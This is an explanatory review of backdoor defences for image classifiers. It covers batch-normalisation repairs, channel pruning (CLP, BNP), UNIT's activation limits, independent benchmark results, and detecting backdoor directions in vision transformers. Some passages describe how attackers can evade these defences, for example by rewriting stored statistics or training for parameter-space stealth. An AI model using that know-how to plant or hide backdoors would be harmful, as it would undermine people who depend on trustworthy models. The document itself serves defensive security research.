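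These four tests are easier for the defence than real use would be. The rectangle search can't extract a warp or a pattern spread over the whole image, so Zhou and colleagues produced the triggered images with the attacks themselves. A real defender would first need another way to recover the trigger. Zhou and colleagues also report only clean accuracy and ASR, not how many triggered signs the repaired networks classified correctly.

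### Is the backdoor stored in the BN layers?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from these repairs that the backdoor "is hidden in the Batch Normalization layers". They suggest that, during poisoned training, certain channels start to give positive outputs for triggered images and negative outputs for clean ones. The next step removes the negative outputs, so only the trigger's signal is passed on.

The neuron in the worked example behaves this way. Its recorded statistics turn an average clean value into −0.28 and a triggered one into 2.50. But the BN layer only sets where zero falls. The gap of 5 between clean and triggered values comes from the convolution filter before it, and without that gap no choice of mean, scale or shift could separate the two. So even if changing the BN layer stops the backdoor from working, that doesn't show the backdoor was stored there.

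Zhou and colleagues' VGG16 had a working backdoor but no BN layers. Li and colleagues point out that their repair method, BNA, doesn't need a network with BN, because someone can insert a BN layer between any two layers after training. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, the new layer changes nothing at first. If adjusting it then disabled the backdoor, the backdoor could hardly have been stored in that layer, which didn't exist when the attacker planted it. But Li and colleagues tested BNA only on networks that already had BN, so this argument is untested.

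BN layers also have so much influence over a network that repairing it by changing only them is weak evidence of where the problem was. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze networks' random initial weights and trained only the scale and shift in each BN layer. In a ResNet with 110 layers, these made up only 0.48% of the parameters, but training them gave 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 93.3% for training everything.

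With 866 layers, accuracy rose to 82%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in each channel, instead of the BN parameters, gave only 56%, so the position of the BN parameters matters as well as their number. Each scale or shift acts on a whole channel. The networks learned, in part, which random channels to ignore, and Frankle and colleagues found that between a quarter and a half of the scales had shrunk almost to zero.

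If training only the BN parameters can turn random filters into a fairly good classifier, it is no surprise that changing them can suppress one unwanted behaviour in a trained network, wherever that behaviour is stored. The same applies to methods that change only the recorded statistics. A BN layer in test mode is a linear function, and as long as γ isn't zero, choosing μ and σ can give it any shift and any scale with the same sign as γ. BNA can therefore make almost the same changes as training γ and β. BN-cleaning changes the same two numbers in each channel, but the triggered images determine their values.

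Other defences change other parts of the network. BNP, for instance, prunes convolution filters. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a method that fine-tunes a single layer of ordinary weights on clean images and penalises changes that would harm what the network has learned about clean data. Since changes to different parts of the network could each remove the same backdoor, a successful repair does not necessarily show where the backdoor was stored.

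A better test would swap the BN layers between a backdoored network and a clean one that started from the same weights. If the backdoor moved with the BN layers, that would strongly support Zhou and colleagues' claim. The closest experiment so far is probably Qin and colleagues' federated one, in which keeping each client's BN layers local weakened the backdoor. This shows that the attacker's BN layers affected how well the backdoor worked, but the shared weights may still have detected the trigger.

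Given Frankle and colleagues' results on how much the BN scales and shifts can do with existing features, an attacker might be able to plant a backdoor in a clean, trained network by training only those parameters. Restoring the original BN layers would then remove the backdoor completely. However, Zhou and colleagues' networks learned their backdoors through ordinary training on poisoned data, which changes the filters too.

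### Tuning only the BN layers on clean images

The most convenient repair would be to train only the BN layers on a few clean images, which would not require finding the trigger. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this on a backdoored network. Frankle and colleagues' results suggest that the BN layers could suppress a backdoor if they were trained to do so, but training on clean images may not have that effect.

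Gradient descent changes a parameter only if doing so would alter the error on the images it uses. Suppose a backdoor neuron's output is below zero for every clean image, and the next step sets negative values to zero. Small changes to that channel's scale and shift then have no effect on the error, so gradient descent doesn't change them and the trigger still works. The neuron in the worked example does have some clean values above zero, but training would adjust its scale and shift to suit those values, not to block the trigger. If the recorded statistics were also updated on clean images, the trigger's output would grow, as it did in the second row of the first table.

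A high learning rate might still disrupt the backdoor by accident. Some indirect evidence comes from ownership marks, which developers hide in a network's BN scales to prove that it is theirs. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2026), in *On the Vulnerabilities and Data-Free Removal of Watermarks in Batch Normalization Layers*, tuned only the BN layers of a marked VGG16 on clean data at 100 times the usual learning rate. The share of the mark's bits read correctly fell from 96.6% to 76.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

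## How well do these backdoor defences hold up in other researchers' tests?

Most independent evidence is about channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which removes channels that are unusually sensitive to their inputs. In some outside tests, CLP removes simple backdoors about as well as its inventors reported. In others, it leaves the backdoor working or ruins the network, even when the attack, dataset and architecture are the same.

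It is unclear whether anyone other than their inventors has tested BN statistics-based pruning (BNP), Batch Normalization Alteration (BNA), BN-cleaning, BN-unlearning, BNGuard or PBP. None of the six appears in the three comparisons below or among the 16 defences in a large 2025 review. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that supplies ready-made backdoored networks, is the natural place to look for such tests or to run them.

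### CLP in three outside tests

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, compared CLP with a new defence of their own. So did Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UNIT*, and Li and colleagues in their 2024 paper on magnitude-based pruning. All three used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a standard poisoning rate of 10%. Before pruning, the attacks in the table had an ASR of at least 97.8%, and clean accuracy was between 91.2% and 94.8%. Each cell gives the ASR after CLP, with clean accuracy in brackets:

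| Attack | Iwahana and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 33.1% (91.3%) | 1.3% (91.5%) | 1.2% (92.4%) |
| Trojan | 1.2% (84.0%) | 2.9% (91.2%) | – |
| Blended | 30.5% (90.1%) | 1.7% (90.6%) | – |
| WaNet | 100% (10.2%) | 6.4% (90.6%) | – |
| Input-aware | 7.4% (90.2%) | 4.7% (93.2%) | – |
| LIRA | 3.9% (88.6%) | 60.6% (80.4%) | – |
| Refool | – | – | 36.2% (92.1%) |

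CLP's inventors reported an average ASR of 2.8% and clean accuracy of 93.4% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' results in the table are fairly close to that, except for LIRA. Iwahana and colleagues' results are much worse for several attacks. Both groups used the same poisoning rate, and CLP uses no clean data, so neither the poisoning rate nor the amount of clean data can explain the difference between their results.

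The pruning threshold probably explains part of it. Li and colleagues tuned each defence's settings for the best results against the different attacks. A real defender couldn't do that without knowing the trigger, so the reported figures are closer to the best CLP can achieve than to what a user should expect.

CLP failed in a different way in Iwahana and colleagues' test on WaNet. The pruned network had an accuracy of 10.2% and an ASR of 100%, which with ten classes means that it assigned almost every image to the attacker's target class, with or without the trigger. CLP had evidently removed channels that the network needed. Anyone with a few dozen clean images would notice this and raise the threshold, so it is fairer to leave WaNet out of the average. For the other five attacks, the average ASR is 15.2% and the average clean accuracy is 88.8%, still much worse than the inventors' figures.

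On German traffic signs, CLP seems to have removed too little in two cases. Iwahana and colleagues found that *BadNets* still had an ASR of 93.0% and Blended 99.4%, while clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On TinyImageNet, CLP brought every attack's ASR below 10% but removed too much, reducing average clean accuracy from 62.2% to 52.6%, and to 35.1% in the *BadNets* network. CLP's inventors lost only one point of clean accuracy on that dataset, using a threshold they had raised for it.

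Other pruning methods gave equally inconsistent results. After adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), the Blended attack had an ASR of 91.1% in Iwahana and colleagues' tests and 0.9% in Li and colleagues'. The backdoored networks may have differed too, since one group trained for 100 passes through the data and the other for 200. CLP did far better in Iwahana and colleagues' tests against LIRA, whose faint trigger comes from a second network and varies with the image, so it seems unlikely that they simply ran CLP badly. But none of the three groups was neutral, because each was comparing CLP with its own method.

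### Subtle triggers, larger images and rarer poisoning

CLP did worse against several attacks that its inventors had not tested. Cheng and colleagues found that it lowered the ASR of a photo-filter trigger only from 99.6% to 48.1%. Two recent clean-label attacks, COMBAT and NARCISSUS, still succeeded 50.9% and 84.6% of the time against CLP. Other defences also had limited success against these two attacks. Of the six defences compared, CLP was second best against COMBAT and worst against NARCISSUS.

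Part of the explanation may be that a filter that alters every pixel can work without the very sensitive channels that CLP looks for. It can't be the whole explanation, because CLP sometimes removes Blended, which also covers the entire picture. Cheng and colleagues suggest that, under the new clean-label attacks, the signals from clean and triggered images differ only extremely subtly.

Pruning also works less well when some channels serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task. Cheng and colleagues showed this with another method, RNP, on a Refool backdoor. As they pruned more channels, ASR and clean accuracy fell together, so no threshold would have removed the backdoor without a serious loss of clean accuracy.

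Larger images were harder for CLP too. Li and colleagues tested it on 12 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34. Across six attacks, the average ASR fell from 96.7% to 21.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.6% to 82.2%. Even removing the *BadNets* patch lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points.

These groups did not test CLP at lower poisoning rates, but Cheng and colleagues tested three other existing defences at such rates. The *BadNets* patch still had an ASR of 100% when only 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images (about 50) carried it. ANP reduced the ASR to 37.3% at that rate, and to 7.6% when 1% of the images carried the patch.

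BNP might do even worse against such rare triggers. In the earlier worked example, the divergence BNP measures for the backdoor neuron would be only about 0.00016 at a rate of 0.1%. Chance alone would produce more than ten times that with 500 independent clean values.

### How researchers usually test defences

In 2025, Abad and colleagues, whose earlier study compared how easily different architectures learn a backdoor, published *The Last Line of Defense*, a review of how backdoor defences are tested. They read 183 papers. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and tries to evade it. Only nine papers reported how well the attacks were hidden.

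They also ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks and four architectures. NAD, one of the methods BNA's inventors used for comparison, performed best overall on CIFAR-100 but severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet. Only Metasift, which acts before training, did well on ImageNet, with an ASR of about 1% or less and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. But on CIFAR-100, Metasift stopped the NARCISSUS attack only by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%.

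These experiments don't include a BN-based defence, so they are indirect evidence about CLP, BNP and BNA. But they give a strong reason not to assume that good results on CIFAR-10 will carry over to large photographs, and the inventors of all three defences did much of their testing on CIFAR-10.

### Attackers who control training

Researchers have known since the first pruning defences that an attacker could prepare for them. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg pruned the neurons that were least active on clean inputs. This cut the attack success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, a speech backdoor from 77% to 13% and a traffic-sign backdoor from 98% to 35%. They then described a "pruning-aware" attacker who could evade this defence.

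BNP is especially vulnerable because an attacker who supplies the finished network can rewrite the recorded statistics to hide the mismatch that BNP looks for. Even without this tampering, two attacks that bring clean and triggered signals closer together still succeeded about 37% of the time against BNP in its inventors' own tests.

Rewriting the statistics does not defeat CLP, so the attacker has to hide the backdoor another way. Li and colleagues' results suggest this is possible. CLP left an average ASR of 4.1% for seven of their ten attacks, but 58.8% to 65.9% for the other three. Those were LIRA, which they class as adaptive, and two attacks that work through the network's internal features.

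Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 attacks against 17 defences, including CLP. Defences that examine or change the weights could mitigate even attacks whose triggers were hard to see or whose internal signals were hard to separate from clean ones. A new attack, also designed to be hard to detect in the weights, resisted pruning and fine-tuning better than all 12. CLP's best results are therefore a better guide for someone who trained a network on suspect data than for someone who downloaded a finished one.

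Concealment doesn't defeat every defence, though. Cheng and colleagues' method, UNIT, limits how high each channel's value can go, much like the clipping limits in the general form of BNA, but without an estimated trigger. It works as follows:

1. Pass clean images through the network and set each channel's limit at its mean plus four standard deviations.
2. Lower the limits by gradient descent, with a separate limit for every channel.
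3. Keep the tightest limits that reduce accuracy on held-out clean images by no more than two percentage points.

Against DFST, a trigger that gives pictures a sunlit look, a single rule for all channels could lower the ASR to 4% only by cutting clean accuracy to 40%, whereas separate limits achieved the same ASR with 91.6% clean accuracy. In another test, the attacker trained the network to keep clean and triggered signals close together, and UNIT still lowered the ASR of a *BadNets* patch to about 1%. These results come from UNIT's inventors, so other researchers need to check them, as they do CLP's.

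### Can a removed backdoor return?

A 2024 study by Min, Qin and colleagues, cited in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026), showed that adversarial perturbations can reactivate a backdoor that a defence seemed to have removed. It is unclear whether this also happens after a BN-based repair.

Pruning should be harder to reverse than a change to the recorded statistics, because it sets the filters' weights to zero. BN-cleaning updates those statistics with triggered images but leaves the filters that respond to the trigger in place, so anything that later overwrites the statistics could undo the repair.

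Suppose a defender repairs a network with BN-cleaning and then re-estimates its statistics on foggy images without the trigger. The repaired statistics would be lost, and the backdoor could work again. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images would also replace the repaired statistics within a few dozen batches, but it changes the weights too, which might weaken the backdoor, whereas re-estimation changes only the statistics.

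It is unclear whether anyone has tested this combination. Until someone does, it would be risky to use re-estimation on a network whose backdoor was removed by changing the same statistics.

### Networks without BN

Vision transformers generally use layer normalisation, which stores no means or variances from training, so BNP has no stored statistics to compare and BN-cleaning has none to update. BNA could in principle add new layers to such a network, but its inventors tested it only on networks with BN. CLP compares convolution filters, so it could work on a convolutional network without BN. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that methods of this kind do not transfer directly to transformers.

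Defences that don't need BN often do worse on transformers too. Karayalçin and colleagues cite BackdoorBench results showing a significant drop in performance. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace lowered the ASR to about 7% in a DenseNet, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% in a vision transformer.

Researchers have adapted a few of these defences. For example, Cheng and colleagues applied UNIT's limits to a transformer's attention layers, which pass information between parts of the image. In a test of one attack, *BadNets*, on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 5.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points.

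Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, say that pruning defences designed for vision transformers are lacking, and report preliminary results for one. Their method learns which parts of the network to prune, along with an inverse selection that keeps the suspected backdoor and removes parts needed for the ordinary task. It uses the inverse selection to help generate stand-in triggers, then uses those triggers to improve the original selection.

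### A backdoor direction in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, with an extra list for the whole image. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. A feature the network has learned to recognise may correspond to a fixed combination of many numbers (a direction) rather than a single number, so searching for backdoor neurons one by one makes less sense than in a convolutional network.

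Karayalçin and colleagues looked for such a direction in backdoored networks whose triggers they knew. At each layer, they took the signals from an image with the trigger, subtracted those from the same image without it, and averaged the difference over many images. They then chose the most representative layer's direction, scaled it to length 1 to give r, and removed it from the weight matrices W that add to the lists:

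new W = W − r rᵀW

After this change, a layer can no longer add anything along r. Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8), a clean image produces (5, 0), and the trigger adds 10r, giving (11, 8). Removing the part along r turns both into (3.2, −2.4), so the trigger has no effect.

Pruning a channel is the special case where r points along a single number in the list. Changing a BN layer's mean can't do the same, because it leaves the gap between clean and triggered values unchanged.

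Across 33 backdoored transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, removing the direction lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%. Clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%, and the repaired networks classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly. The method failed only against the Blended attack on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that one direction usually controls the backdoor, but the method isn't a practical defence because finding the direction requires the trigger.

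Karayalçin and colleagues also designed a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. The last layer of the network has a list of weights for each class, which defines the direction that raises that class's score. A backdoor may create a shortcut to the target class, so the detector checks whether weights in the early layers already align unusually well with one of these directions. It adds up the strong alignments for each class and computes

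Z = (highest total − second-highest total) / standard deviation of the other classes' totals

A small minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero. If Z is above 3, the detector flags the network and identifies the class with the highest total as the likely target.

The detector takes about a minute per network. It easily identified WaNet and BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the range of colours in the image. Its results were often borderline for an attack that uses a different invisible trigger for each image, and it missed patch triggers completely. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a transformer can recognise a subtle, spread-out trigger in each patch separately, so information about the trigger reaches the whole-image list in earlier layers than with a fixed patch.

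Defences that look for unusual attention patterns have the opposite weakness, since they work well only against patch triggers. A defender could run both kinds of check, but Karayalçin and colleagues warn that an attacker with full control of training could evade their detector fairly easily.
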